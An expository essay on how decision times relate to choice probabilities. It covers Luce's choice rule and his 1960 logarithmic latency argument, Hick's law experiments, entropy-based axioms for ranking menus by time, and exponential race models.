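# Decision times as a function of choice probabilities: when they track preference

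## Choice probabilities, decision times and what it means for one to track the other

Decision time is the time a person takes from seeing a set of options to choosing one. Psychologists have timed simple judgements since the nineteenth century, and one of their most reliable findings is that people slow down when the options are hard to tell apart. People are also least consistent in these choices. Someone who finds two options about equally good may take one today and the other tomorrow. Since slowness and inconsistency go together, we can ask whether it is possible to calculate how long a choice takes from how often the person picks each option, what formula would do this, and what the time would tell us about the person's preferences.

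### Repeated choices from a menu

A menu is the finite set of options available in one choice. Textbook economics assumes that a person facing the same menu twice will choose the same thing twice. Laboratory subjects often don't, and the classic demonstration is a gambling experiment run at Harvard in 1949. Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, tried to measure the utility people get from small sums of money. Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen received a dollar at the start of each session and then accepted or refused bets on a version of poker dice. A losing bet cost them 5 cents. They faced the same bets many times, and one student answered so erratically that the experimenters could not fit a utility curve to his choices.

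The others were inconsistent in a more orderly way. Woodford (2019), in *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice*, redraws the results for one subject, who could pay 5 cents for an even chance of a prize. He takes the bet more often as the prize grows from 5 to 17 cents, and for several prizes in the middle of the range he sometimes takes it and sometimes refuses. The experimenters needed to know which prize made him indifferent, but it is not obvious how to observe indifference. Moscati wonders whether hesitating for long enough would be a sign of it. Mosteller and Nogee instead defined a subject as indifferent between two options if he chooses each of them half the time.

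The choice probability of an option is the long-run frequency with which a person picks it from a given menu. Decision times also vary from one occasion to the next, so "decision time" will mean the average over repetitions unless the whole distribution matters. Every measured time includes some non-decision time, which the person spends seeing the options and moving a hand to respond. This time is present even when the menu has only one option.

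Rommeswinkel (2025) points out in *Procedural Mixture Sets* that experimenters often average over a group of people instead of over one person's repeated choices. This can be misleading. Suppose half of a group always flies and the other half always takes the bus. The pooled choices split 50/50, but everyone decides quickly because each person clearly prefers one option.

### Luce's rule

Nothing so far connects a person's choice probabilities in one menu with those in another. The best-known connection is a rule due to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Each option *a* has a fixed positive weight *w(a)*, and the probability of choosing it from a menu is its weight divided by the menu's total weight:

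P(*a* from menu *A*) = *w(a)* / (sum of *w(b)* over all options *b* in *A*)

In Rommeswinkel's example, a traveller chooses between an airplane, a bus and a car, with probabilities that fit weights of 1, 1 and 3. When all three are available, the weights total 5, so the traveller flies 20% of the time, takes the bus 20% and drives 60%. Without the bus, the weights total 4, so the traveller flies 25% of the time and drives 75%. Driving is three times as likely as flying whether or not the bus is available.

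This constancy is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It means that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same in every menu containing both. Luce's rule implies IIA because the menu's total weight cancels out of the ratio. If every probability is positive, IIA also implies Luce's rule, because the choice probabilities in the largest menu can serve as weights and IIA then fixes the probabilities in all the smaller menus.

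IIA is known to be implausible when some options are near-duplicates. Suppose the traveller chooses the airplane and the bus with equal probability, and we add a second bus that differs only in colour. Luce's rule then gives each option a probability of one third, so the traveller flies less often merely because there are two buses. Hardly anyone would behave like that. The rule is more plausible when the options are all about equally distinct, and any theory of decision times built on it has the same limitation.

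### Bigger differences, more consistent and faster choices

Mosteller and Nogee's rising curve is an example of a psychometric function, in which a larger utility difference makes choices more consistent. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell* why this finding is not circular, even though the experimenters inferred the utilities from the same subjects' choices. Mosteller and Nogee derived utilities only from bets that a subject took about half the time, so the remaining bets could serve as a check. In those bets, subjects did not always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but they chose it more often when the estimated difference was larger.

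The difference that matters is the one on the person's own scale, which need not match the experimenter's. Woodford illustrates this with a 1984 experiment in which subjects judged at a glance which of two sheets had more Xs typed on it. With 25 Xs on the reference sheet, a difference of about 3 was enough for subjects to judge correctly three times in four. With 100 Xs they needed a difference of about 12, and with 400 about 32. We should expect something similar with money, since an extra dollar matters more when added to two dollars than to two hundred.

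The chronometric function is the companion relation for time, in which a larger utility difference makes choices faster. Its best-known demonstration involves numbers rather than preferences. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked adults which of two digits was larger. Adults almost never get this wrong, but they take longer when the digits are close, as with 5 and 6, than when they are far apart, as with 2 and 9.

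The pattern also holds for matters of taste. A study from 1937 found it for favourite colours, and Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found it in four data sets covering risky bets, money now or later, and the division of money with a stranger. They first estimated a preference parameter for each subject from choices alone. For money over time, this was a discount rate *k*, with an amount *x* after *D* days worth *x*/(1 + *kD*) today. They then calculated the parameter value at which a person would be indifferent for each question. For $25 today against $40 in thirty days, that value is 0.02 (the article prints 0.0125, which does not solve its equation). Average decision times were longest when the subject's parameter equalled the indifference value, and fell as it moved above or below that value. This held with time limits of three and ten seconds, and with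 no limit.

### How even is a choice?

For two options it is easy to say which of two menus is the closer call: the one with probabilities nearer to 50/50. With three or more options we need a measure, and the usual one is Shannon entropy, after the founder of information theory. For a menu with choice probabilities p₁, …, pₙ it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where an option with probability zero contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For a 50/50 choice, each option contributes 0.5 × 1, and the entropy is 1 bit. For 75/25, the likelier option contributes 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.31 and the other 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which makes 0.81 bits. A choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of zero, and four equally likely options have 2 bits.

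Rommeswinkel adds invented decision times to the transport example. Each time is half a second of non-decision time plus one second per bit of entropy.

| Menu | Choice probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus only | 100% | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Airplane, train | 20%, 80% | 0.72 | 1.2 s |
| Airplane, car | 25%, 75% | 0.81 | 1.3 s |
| Airplane, bus | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.5 s |
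| Airplane, bus, car | 20%, 20%, 60% | 1.37 | 1.9 s |

The half second of non-decision time changes the proportions between the menus' times but not their order. Choosing between airplane and car is about 13% quicker in total time than choosing between airplane and bus, and about a fifth quicker once the non-decision time is subtracted. Anyone who wants to infer more than the order of the menus from decision times therefore needs a good estimate of the non-decision time.

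### Three claims under one phrase

"Decision times respect preference" can mean at least three things, and a finding that supports one of them may leave the others untouched.

The claim that decision times track choice probabilities can be about menus, meaning that a person takes longer the more evenly their choices spread over a menu. This version requires only choice frequencies and decision times, with no notion of utility, and it applies to menus of any size. Rommeswinkel starts from this kind of comparison, an ordering of menus by "takes at least as long as". Measures of evenness agree when each menu has two options, but they can disagree when menus differ in size. Entropy ranks the three-way transport choice as more even than the 50/50 choice between airplane and bus, while the share of the favourite gives the opposite ranking, since the favourite gets 60% in the larger menu and 50%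 in the smaller. For menus of different sizes, the claim therefore depends on the measure used, and a good argument for entropy in particular would be useful.

Tracking can also mean that decisions take longer when the utility difference between two options is smaller. This relationship, the chronometric function, can be used to measure strength of preference. Konovalov and Krajbich give the example of Anne and Bob, who can each have $25 today or $40 in two weeks. Both choose the $40, so their choices don't show who is more patient. But Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10, which suggests that she found waiting more attractive and is more patient. This inference could be wrong if Bob reads slowly, or if Anne used a rule of thumb while Bob did the calculations.

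These two claims often lead to the same prediction, because a smaller utility difference usually brings the choice probabilities closer together. They differ when choices are perfectly consistent. In the digit experiment, people pick the larger number practically every time, whether the pair is 5 and 6 or 2 and 9. Entropy is therefore close to zero for both pairs and cannot explain why 5 and 6 takes longer, but the size of the difference can. The experiment supports the claim that decision times follow differences over the claim that choice probabilities alone determine them.

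The remaining claim is that decision times, taken together with choices, show the direction of preference, meaning which option the person prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that choices alone do not establish this without assumptions about the noise in them. Someone who picks *x* over *y* 60% of the time might like *x* slightly better on most occasions and *y* very much better on the rest, in which case *y* could have the higher utility on average. Decision times can help to rule this out, because strong feelings in favour of *y* should produce fast choices of *y*.

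### Why a time cannot show which option is better

Under all three claims, we cannot tell which option a person prefers from the decision time alone, without seeing the choice. If the time depends on how evenly the choices split, then 75% for the airplane and 25% for the car gives the same time as 25% and 75%, because swapping the two probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged. If the time depends on the utility difference, it depends only on the size of that difference, not on which option has the higher utility. If we had seen only that Anne took 5 seconds, and not what she chose, we could not have told whether she was very patient or very impatient.

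Konovalov and Krajbich propose getting round this by asking a second question. Suppose Anne and Bob each take 5 seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, and we do not see what they choose. We then raise the later amount to $50. Anne now takes 6 seconds and Bob takes 4. The change made waiting more attractive, so it should have made the choice easier for a patient person and harder for an impatient one. Konovalov and Krajbich conclude that Bob is patient and Anne is impatient.

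The method is ingenious, but it relies on outside knowledge about preferences, namely that people would rather have $50 than $40. It also needs the change to be small. An extra $10 could move Bob from mildly preferring the $25 to strongly preferring to wait, and he would decide faster in that case too. Finally, the example assumes that only strength of preference affects decision time, which is why the two authors use many questions per person with real data.

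### Why economists left the clock out

The dominant approach to preferences in economics, revealed preference, infers what people want only from what they choose. If people always choose the option they like better, their choices are enough to rank the options, and decision times would add little. Psychologists had long analysed times and choices together, but economists had not. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, find that until recently even behavioural economists, who borrow most from psychology, did not do so. The field's best-known models of risk, fairness and impatience do not predict how long people take to decide.

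Mosteller and Nogee presented the psychologists' idea of fluctuating judgement to economists in 1951, in one of the discipline's leading journals. Moscati argues that economists could set such ideas aside because expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by their probability-weighted utility, seemed to predict risky choices reasonably well. They had to return to the psychology only when strong evidence against the theory accumulated in the 1970s.

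Lack of data is no longer much of a reason for not using decision times, at least in laboratory work. Computerised experiments can record them at almost no cost, and Jordan (2025) notes in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that even experiments designed without times in mind contain time stamps from which researchers can recover them.

People spend longest on close choices, which should trouble an economist because someone who is nearly indifferent loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly and so has least to gain from deliberating. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) built a model in which people do not spend valuable time on choices that do not matter, and they concede that the long times observed for lotteries of similar utility appear to contradict it.

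Close choices take longer partly because people do not know at the start that they are close, and it takes longer to discover that two options are about equally good than to notice that one is clearly better. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The allocation of time in decision-making*, showed that if a person's estimates of value are noisy and improve with thought, the best policy is to spend less time when the gap between the options is relatively large. Their subjects made 27 choices between sooner and later rewards, and their model accounted for 54% of the variance in average decision time.

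This seems right about the first few seconds of a hard choice but less convincing about the rest. Someone who has compared two similar options for a long time without deciding which is better has already learned that little is at stake, and could toss a coin. People apparently don't do this often enough. In *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014) consistently found that subjects spent time inefficiently on choices where they were close to indifferent, and that a simple intervention made them better off. So a long decision time doesn't by itself show that much depends on the choice.

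## Luce's 1960 argument that latency is a logarithm of choice probability

In a 1960 chapter, *Response Latencies and Probabilities*, Luce asked what his rule for choice probabilities would imply for decision times, which he called latencies. Assuming that people choose by eliminating options one after another, he concluded that the average time to choose an option is a logarithm of the probability of choosing it. Averaging this time over all the options in a menu gives Shannon entropy.

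### The premises

Luce assumes that a person choosing from a menu of *n* options discards them one at a time until one is left. The decision time is the sum of the times taken by each discard. The person's choices obey Luce's rule, both in the full menu and in the smaller menus that the discards leave behind. Luce also assumes that, for a given menu, the average time for choosing an option is a continuous function of that option's probability. Two options that the person chooses equally often therefore take equally long on average, and a tiny change in probability cannot make the average time jump.

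Luce's last premise is the strongest. It assumes that two equally likely choices cannot take different amounts of time to make. This excludes, for example, a traveller who takes the bus on half of all days after a quick glance at the weather and flies on the other half after an hour of comparing fares.

### How likely each option is to go first

Luce's rule determines which option the person is likely to discard first. Write P(*x*) for the probability of choosing *x* from the full menu, and D(*y*) for the probability of discarding *y* first. Once *y* has gone, the person chooses *x* from the rest with probability P(*x*)/(1 − P(*y*)). To end up with *x*, the person has to discard some other option first and then choose *x* from what remains, so

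P(*x*) = sum, over every *y* other than *x*, of D(*y*) × P(*x*)/(1 − P(*y*)).

If we divide by P(*x*), the terms D(*y*)/(1 − P(*y*)) add up to 1 when we leave out the term for *x*. This is true whichever option *x* is. Leaving out any one of the *n* terms gives the same total, so the terms must all be equal, and each must be 1/(*n* − 1). Therefore

D(*y*) = (1 − P(*y*))/(*n* − 1).

Suppose the traveller flies 20% of the time, takes the bus 20% and drives 60%. The traveller first discards the airplane with probability 0.4, the bus with probability 0.4 or the car with probability 0.2. The traveller can end up flying by discarding the bus (0.4) and then preferring the airplane to the car (0.25), or by discarding the car (0.2) and then preferring the airplane to the bus (0.5). Each route has a probability of 0.1, so the total is 0.2, which matches the 20% of the time the traveller flies.

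It is no accident that the two routes are equally likely. With this formula for D(*y*), every term in the sum for P(*x*) equals P(*x*)/(*n* − 1). Among the occasions when a person chooses *x*, each of the other options was therefore the first to go equally often. If the time spent on a discard has no bearing on what happens afterwards, the average times obey a simple additive relation:

time for *x* = average, over every *y* other than *x*, of (time to discard *y* + time to choose *x* from the rest).

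### From adding times to a logarithm

Along each route, the times add and the probabilities multiply. If the bus is discarded first, the airplane's probability of 0.2 is 0.8 × 0.25, where 0.8 is the probability of not choosing the bus. If the car is discarded first, it is 0.4 × 0.5.

The shortest way from here to a formula is to suppose that every route to an option takes the same time on average, and that the time to discard an option depends only on that option's probability. Write Q for 1 − P(*y*), and P for the probability of choosing *x* from the rest. The time for a response with probability PQ is then one part that depends on Q, for the discard, plus another that depends on P, for the remaining choice. If we count every time from the value it would have for a certain choice, both parts and their sum turn out to be the same function F:

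F(PQ) = F(P) + F(Q).

The supposition about routes rules out a formula in which time is inversely related to probability, A + B/P, which would also fit the discarding process if the times only had to be correct on average over the routes. The equation also requires menus of at least three options, because with two, no choice remains after the first discard. It applies to pairs only because pairs remain when people discard options from larger menus.

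Logarithms turn products into sums, so F(P) = −B log P satisfies the equation. If F is continuous, no other form does. Setting Q equal to P gives F(P²) = 2F(P), and similarly F(P³) = 3F(P) and F(√P) = ½F(P). So once we know how much longer a choice with probability one half takes than a certain one, we know that a probability of one quarter adds twice as much time, one eighth three times as much, and 0.71 (the square root of one half) half as much. The same reasoning gives the time for every fractional power of one half. These powers come as close as we like to any probability, but they leave some out, such as one third. If F is continuous, its value at one third must fit the values at nearby powers, so the whole curve is a logarithm.

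Without continuity the equation has other solutions, as Georg Hamel proved in 1905. Over any range of probabilities, however narrow, each of these solutions takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values. Decision times cannot be negative, so these solutions could not describe anyone, and Luce could have ruled them out by assuming only that times are never negative. Continuity is therefore a weaker assumption here than the assumptions that people discard options in sequence and that only probabilities matter.

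### Times for single responses and for whole menus

Luce's Theorem 4 gives the average time for choosing *x* as

A − B log P(*x*),

where A and B are constants for a given menu and can differ between menus. In the short derivation above, B is the same for a menu and its sub-menus, but Luce's statement is looser. To get the average time for the menu, we weight the time for each response by its probability. The A's add up to A, and the logarithms add up to B times the Shannon entropy:

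average decision time = A + B × H.

In a 75/25 choice, using natural logarithms, the likelier response takes A + 0.29B on average and the other takes A + 1.39B. The average over both is A + 0.56B, compared with A + 0.69B for an even split. The invented transport times have this form, with A at half a second and B at one second per bit. The traveller who drives 75% of the time and flies 25% would take 0.9 seconds to choose the car and 2.5 seconds to choose the airplane, which averages to the 1.3 seconds in the table.

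The discarding process helps to explain why decision time should grow so slowly with the size of the menu. Suppose four options are equally attractive and discards take no fixed time. The first discard takes 0.29B, the next 0.41B and the last 0.69B, for a total of 1.39B, which is B log 4. Early discards are quick because most of the options will be discarded anyway. If each discard also took some fixed time, A would increase with every option added and the total would grow faster than a logarithm. So the theorem doesn't determine how decision times in a menu of eight compare with those in a menu of two unless we know how A and B change with the menu.

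The formula for single responses is a much stronger claim than the formula for the menu's average. It implies that people take longer to make a response the less often they make it, with no upper limit. A response that someone makes once in a thousand times should take A + 6.9B, but it adds only 0.007B to the menu's average. The average could also follow entropy even if the formula for single responses were wrong, for instance if both responses in the 75/25 choice took A + 0.56B. Rommeswinkel derived entropy in 2025 from conditions on the times of whole menus, without Luce's claim about single responses.

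### Hick's lamps and Hyman's words

By 1960, psychologists had already found a pattern resembling Luce's second formula in experiments where people responded to signals. Hick's law, or the Hick–Hyman law, is the finding that average response time increases linearly with the entropy of the signals. *How Relevant is Hick’s Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) reviews seventy years of these experiments for designers of human-computer interfaces.

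William Hick arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle, and one of them lit up at random every five seconds. The participant rested each finger on a Morse key and pressed the key that matched the lit lamp. Hick was the only participant in the first experiment. He practised for more than 8,000 trials, varied the number of lamps in use from two to ten, and threw out his errors. His times fitted a + b log(*n* + 1) better than a + b log *n*. He attributed the extra 1 to the participant's uncertainty about whether any lamp would light. In a second experiment, he and one other person deliberately made errors, and Hick calculated how much information about the lamps their responses still carried. The time again grew in proportion to the information, so responding carelessly saved about as much time as the lost information would predict.

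Ray Hyman's 1953 experiment is closer to what Luce needs. His participants answered each lamp with a word, and he varied the entropy in three ways: changing the number of lamps, making some lamps light more often than others, and introducing rules about which lamp could follow which. He suggested that a straight line fitted the times between 0 and 3 bits. Changing the frequencies while keeping the same lamps does not change the menu, so A and B should stay fixed and Luce's formula makes a definite prediction. Adding lamps does change the menu, and the theorem would then allow almost any result.

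The formula for single responses is less accurate. Paul Fitts and colleagues found in 1963 that people respond to very improbable signals faster than it predicts. At such low probabilities, −B log P rises most steeply, and errors in the formula are hardest to detect from a menu's average response time.

### Uncertainty about the signal

Using these experiments as evidence about choice raises a more basic difficulty. In Luce's theory, P is the probability that a person will choose an option from a menu. In Hick's experiment, the uncertainty was about which lamp would light. Once a lamp lit, only one key was correct, and a well-trained participant nearly always pressed it. Each key's frequency over the whole session therefore matched its lamp's, so we can put those frequencies into Luce's formula. But participants were not wavering between keys as a person might waver between two equally good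 lotteries.

*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a simulated agent's response time in a given situation as a baseline plus a multiple of an information cost. The cost measures how far the agent's response probabilities in that situation differ from its response probabilities overall. In Hick's lamp task, the right key has a probability of 1 once its lamp is lit and a probability of P over the session, so the cost is −log P, which is Luce's formula. But the model disagrees with Luce about close choices. If someone faces the same menu every day and picks each of two options half the time, the probabilities in that situation are the same as the overall ones, so the cost is zero and the model predicts the fastest possible response. Luce's formula predicts a slower response here than when one option is almost always chosen.

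Hick and Hyman could not separate uncertainty about the signal from uncertainty about the response, because each signal had its own response. Wifall, Hazeltine and Mordkoff, in *The roles of stimulus and response uncertainty in forced-choice performance*, estimated the two effects separately for spoken responses to visual signals. Uncertainty about the response accounted for most of the combined effect. This is somewhat encouraging for Luce's argument, although the signal still dictated the response. The result may not hold for every task. *The oculomotor signature of expected surprise* found, to the experimenters' surprise, that Hick's law fitted the timing of eye movements towards a target even though only one final response was possible.

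### Kellogg's brightness judgements

Luce also compared his formula with data on uncertain judgements, which Kellogg had collected by timing people as they judged differences in brightness. The curve of A − B log P against P drops steeply at low probabilities and levels off towards certainty, so it lies below a straight line between its ends. Luce found that Kellogg's data contradicted the formula, because the times curved the other way.

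Irwin objected that the data came from seven separate experiments, so there was no reason to expect one curve to fit them all. This is fair, since the theorem allows A and B to differ between menus. But an experiment with two possible answers gives only two average times, and two free constants can fit both, so the formula then predicts only that the rarer answer is slower. Even this is open to doubt, because in the simplest version of the drift-diffusion model, the standard account of two-option decisions, both answers are equally fast on average.

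A better test would keep the menu fixed, change how often a person chooses each option, and record the times for each response separately. Hyman could do this by lighting some lamps more often than others. It is much harder with preferences, because getting someone to choose the airplane more often usually requires making it cheaper or faster, which arguably makes it a different option.

### Where Hick's law holds and where it fails

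Liu and colleagues conclude that the straight line is reliable for simple tasks between about 1 and 4 bits, or 2 to 16 equally likely signals. Above 4 bits, the law usually predicts times that are too long, and people seldom need more than a second however many signals there are. Naming words is an exception, since one experimenter found a straight line up to about 10 bits. The law also breaks down when people make many errors, because past a certain point they lose information faster than they save time.

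Even within the reliable range, the slope depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Extra time per bit |
|---|---|
| Pressing the key that belongs to a lamp (Hick) | about 200 ms |
| A task before and after two months of practice | 73 ms, then 23 ms |
| Touching a highlighted command with a set finger | 32 ms |
| Touching it with one of several fingers | 8 ms |
| Moving a mouse to a highlighted command | 4 ms |
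| Pressing a vibrator that buzzes under one's own finger | almost none |
| Reading a numeral aloud | almost none |

Going from two signals to eight adds 400 milliseconds at Hick's slope, but only 8 milliseconds with the mouse. The slope is shallow when the signal naturally indicates its response, and it becomes shallower with practice. After six months of training, one person responded to ten signals as quickly as to two. In another study, response times for 31 and 1,023 signals were almost the same after more than 75,000 trials.

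Eye movements are a further exception. *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments in which the time to start a quick eye movement, or to begin following a moving target, did not depend on the number of possible responses.

These results count against the idea that entropy alone determines response time. Reading one of eight numerals aloud and pressing one of eight keys both involve 3 bits, yet reading the numerals takes almost no extra time. The slope B must therefore depend partly on how difficult it is to get from the signal to the response. Luce's theorem can accommodate this, because B can differ between menus, but then we cannot use a value of B from one kind of choice to predict response times for another. In particular, we should not apply Hick's 200 milliseconds per bit to choices between holidays or lotteries.

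Liu and colleagues also point out that Hick's law is not a reason to split long menus into short ones, though designers often cite it as one. If the law applied to a website offering 32 cars, choosing from a single page would take a + 5b. Choosing one of four colours and then one of eight cars would take 2a + 5b, because the 2 bits and 3 bits still add up to 5 but the shopper spends the fixed time a twice. The bits add for the same reason that the times add in Luce's equation. Sorting the cars by colour may well help in practice, but that is because searching a page of 32 cars probably takes far longer than a logarithm would suggest.

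### Other ways to get a logarithm

Processes other than discarding can produce a straight line in Hick's experiment, which weakens it as evidence for Luce. Usher, Olami and McClelland obtained a logarithm without any discarding, from a race model in which each option gathers its own noisy evidence and the first to reach a threshold wins. With more options, a wrong one is more likely to be ahead at any given moment. To stay equally accurate, a person has to raise the threshold approximately in line with the logarithm of the number of options, and decision times rise with it. In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025), a neural network that accumulates evidence about handwritten digits also takes longer when there are more digits to tell apart, and the increase is approximately logarithmic. The layout of a screen can also produce a logarithm,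 since people searching a hierarchical menu can rule out whole branches at a time.

Hick explained his result by proposing that people transmit information at a fixed maximum rate, like a telephone line. The psychologist Donald Laming rejected this explanation in a passage that *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes. He argued that Shannon's theorem about such channels depends on sophisticated coding, which a participant who responds to one lamp at a time cannot use. This seems to us a sound criticism of the analogy, but it does not affect Luce's argument, because Luce obtained entropy by averaging logarithms and never assumed a channel.

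Related alternatives pose another problem, because a formula for decision times that uses only choice probabilities cannot account for how the options resemble one another. Luce's rule already handles near-duplicates poorly. *A Context-Sensitive Alternative to Hick's Law of Choice Reaction Times* (2023) examines decision times for sets with an internal structure and finds that neither the number of options nor their Shannon entropy predicts the times well.

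## The conditions on decision times over menus: sufficiency, continuity and independence

Luce derived his logarithm by assuming that people choose by discarding options one at a time. Rommeswinkel instead places conditions on how average decision times compare across menus, without assuming anything about the steps people take. Together, these conditions imply that average decision times rank menus in the same order as an entropy of the choice probabilities. How much we should believe this result depends on the conditions, each of which excludes some behaviour that is not obviously unreasonable.

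### An ordering by time

The conditions concern the relation "takes at least as long as" between menus. In the transport example, choosing between airplane and bus takes longer than choosing between airplane and car, and both take longer than when the bus is the only option. The relation orders menus by decision time and doesn't show which menu the traveller would rather face.

Rommeswinkel's relation compares decision times, but it is easy to misread as a preference because it uses economists' symbol for preference and its conditions are adapted from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of preferences over lotteries. In that theory, a coin toss between two prizes is never better than the better prize or worse than the worse one. In contrast, choosing from a combined menu can take longer than choosing from either of its parts. The airplane alone and the bus alone take half a second each,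 but choosing between them takes longer.

The difference is clearest when the options are identical. To someone who cares only about prizes, a coin toss between two identical bus tickets is the same as one bus ticket. But a traveller with two identical buses at the stop still has to pick one, and may first look for a difference between them. Rommeswinkel therefore counts the buses as two options with a probability of 50% each, rather than as one option with a probability of 100%. In the invented data, choosing between the identical buses takes 1.5 seconds, the same as choosing between airplane and bus. That seems too long, but it follows from the sufficiency condition.

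### Positivity, IIA and a rich supply of options

Write T(A) for the average decision time from menu A. Positivity requires that, for any two different options *x* and *y*,

P(*x* from {*x*, *y*}) > 0 and T({*x*, *y*}) > T({*x*}).

So the person sometimes chooses each option in every pair, and takes longer over a pair than over one option alone. The requirement on probabilities excludes pairs such as $5 and $10, where nobody takes the $5. It also excludes the digit comparisons of Moyer and Landauer, at least if we treat their subjects as never making a mistake. The seemingly harmless requirement on times excludes a well-known model of choice.

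IIA keeps the ratio of two options' choice probabilities the same in every menu that contains both, so a smaller choice is unchanged when it is part of a larger one. A traveller who can drive, fly or take the bus, and does not drive, still flies half the time, just as when only the airplane and the bus are available. We can therefore divide the three-way choice into driving or not driving (60/40), followed by airplane or bus (50/50). We can also divide it into flying or not flying (20/80), followed by bus or car (25/75). Both divisions give 20% for the airplane, 20% for the bus and 60% for the car.

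Richness requires that, for every option *x* and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many other options *y* such that the person chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*} with exactly that probability. (Rommeswinkel's formal statement also includes 0 and 1, but positivity rules them out.) No actual collection of transport modes is this rich. Rommeswinkel suggests that, in practice, an experimenter could vary the quality of the options or the chance of receiving them.

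Varying quality creates near-duplicates, such as a hundred buses with slightly different fares, and IIA is least plausible for near-duplicates. Varying the chance of receiving an option seems safer. In *Decision Times in the Luce Model*, Funaki, Ma and Rommeswinkel (2025) offered people household appliances that they could win with a displayed probability *q*. Under their assumptions, an appliance's weight in Luce's rule is a fixed number multiplied by *q* to the power β, where β is specific to the person. If β is 1, halving the chance of winning a kettle halves its weight, and the experimenter can set the weight as finely as desired without adding another kettle.

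### Continuity, and the sufficiency it contains

Continuity of decision times concerns a menu A with *m* options and a sequence of menus that each have *n* options, where *n* is at least *m*. If the choice probabilities of *m* of the options in the sequence approach those in A, and the probabilities of any remaining options approach zero, then the average decision times must approach T(A), the average decision time for A.

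Suppose the traveller has an airplane, a bus and a car, and the bus gets steadily worse. As the probability of choosing the bus falls to zero, the decision time should approach the 1.3 seconds the traveller takes to choose between the airplane and the car. With the formula used for the transport table, a bus that the traveller takes once in a thousand trips adds only about a hundredth of a second.

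The condition also implies sufficiency of choice probabilities, meaning that menus with the same choice probabilities take the same time. Rommeswinkel therefore doesn't need to assume sufficiency separately. For example, let A be airplane and car, and let every menu in the sequence be bus and car. Both menus have probabilities of 25% and 75%, so the probabilities in the sequence already equal those of A, and continuity requires the two times to be equal. Both are 1.3 seconds in the table. By the same argument, all single-option menus take equally long, and two identical buses take as long as an airplane and a bus.

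The continuity condition is much stronger than its name suggests, because it requires menus with the same choice probabilities to have the same decision time. A 25/75 choice between two chocolate bars must take as long as a 25/75 choice between two pension plans, even if each plan comes with forty pages of terms. The condition could hold only for options that take about equally long to read and understand.

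The part of continuity about vanishing options is also doubtful, because a person has to notice a bad option before rejecting it. Thirty-five unappetising snacks around one good one will probably slow the choice even if nobody ever picks them. If every extra option took a fixed time to inspect, the decision time would not converge to T(A) as the probabilities of choosing the extra options went to zero. But continuity holds the number of options fixed while their probabilities shrink, so it still allows a thousand bad options that share 1% of the choices to add noticeably to the time.

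### Independence of decision times

The remaining condition is about adding the same options to two different menus. Let C, D and E be menus, where E has no option in common with C or D. Write C ∪ E for the menu that combines C and E. Suppose the person chooses something from C, when C and E are both available, as often as something from D when D and E are both available:

P(C from C ∪ E) = P(D from D ∪ E).

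Independence then requires that

T(C) ≥ T(D) exactly when T(C ∪ E) ≥ T(D ∪ E).

Let C be bus and car, D the train, and E the airplane. The traveller rejects the airplane 80% of the time whether it is added to C or to D, so the condition applies. Choosing between bus and car takes longer than choosing the train when it is the only option (1.3 seconds against 0.5). The condition therefore requires that choosing among airplane, bus and car take longer than choosing between airplane and train, and it does (1.9 seconds against 1.2).

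Without the requirement of equal totals, adding the same option to two menus can reverse the order of their decision times. The choice between airplane and bus takes longer than the choice between airplane and car. Under the table's formula, however, the menu of airplane, bus and train takes about 1.8 seconds, and that of airplane, car and train about 1.9. The traveller rejects the train only a third of the time in the first menu and half the time in the second, so the difficult choice between airplane and bus comes up less often. Under Luce's rule, equal totals mean that C and D have the same total weight. The requirement fails here because the bus has a weight of 1 and the car a weight of 3; the train has a weight of 4.

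Independence of decision times resembles IIA, but neither implies the other. IIA concerns only choice probabilities, so a person could satisfy it while taking any length of time over any menu. The two conditions are meant to work together. If adding the airplane changed how often the traveller preferred the bus to the car, the choice between bus and car inside the larger menu would no longer be the same choice, and there would be little reason to expect it to be equally difficult.

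### A race that breaks sufficiency

In an exponential race, each option finishes at a random time and the person chooses whichever finishes first. An option with rate *v* has a chance of about *v* times *t* of finishing in the next short interval *t*, however long the race has already lasted, so its finishing time follows an exponential distribution. *Dynamic Facility Location via Exponential Clocks* (2014) lists the standard properties of this distribution, including the lack of memory that makes the race easy to analyse.

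If the rates are 1 and 3, the chance that some option finishes in the next short interval is about 4*t*, and the faster option accounts for three quarters of it. So the person chooses the options 25% and 75% of the time. In general, an option wins with probability equal to its rate divided by the total, which is Luce's rule with rates as weights. The average time until someone finishes is

T(A) = 1 / (sum of the rates in A).

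*Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) states that the whole order of finishing, not just the winner, follows Luce's model. It is as if the person chose the winner by Luce's rule, then the runner-up from the remaining options, and so on.

With rates of 1 and 3, the average time is 0.25. With rates of 2 and 6, the choice probabilities are again 25% and 75%, but the average time is 0.125. Sufficiency and continuity both fail because choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the rates, while times depend on how large the rates are. We might expect this pattern from a person who decides faster between two excellent holidays than between two mediocre ones. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* (Marshall, Reina and colleagues, 2022) reports that times in three-way choices do vary with the overall magnitude of the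 options.

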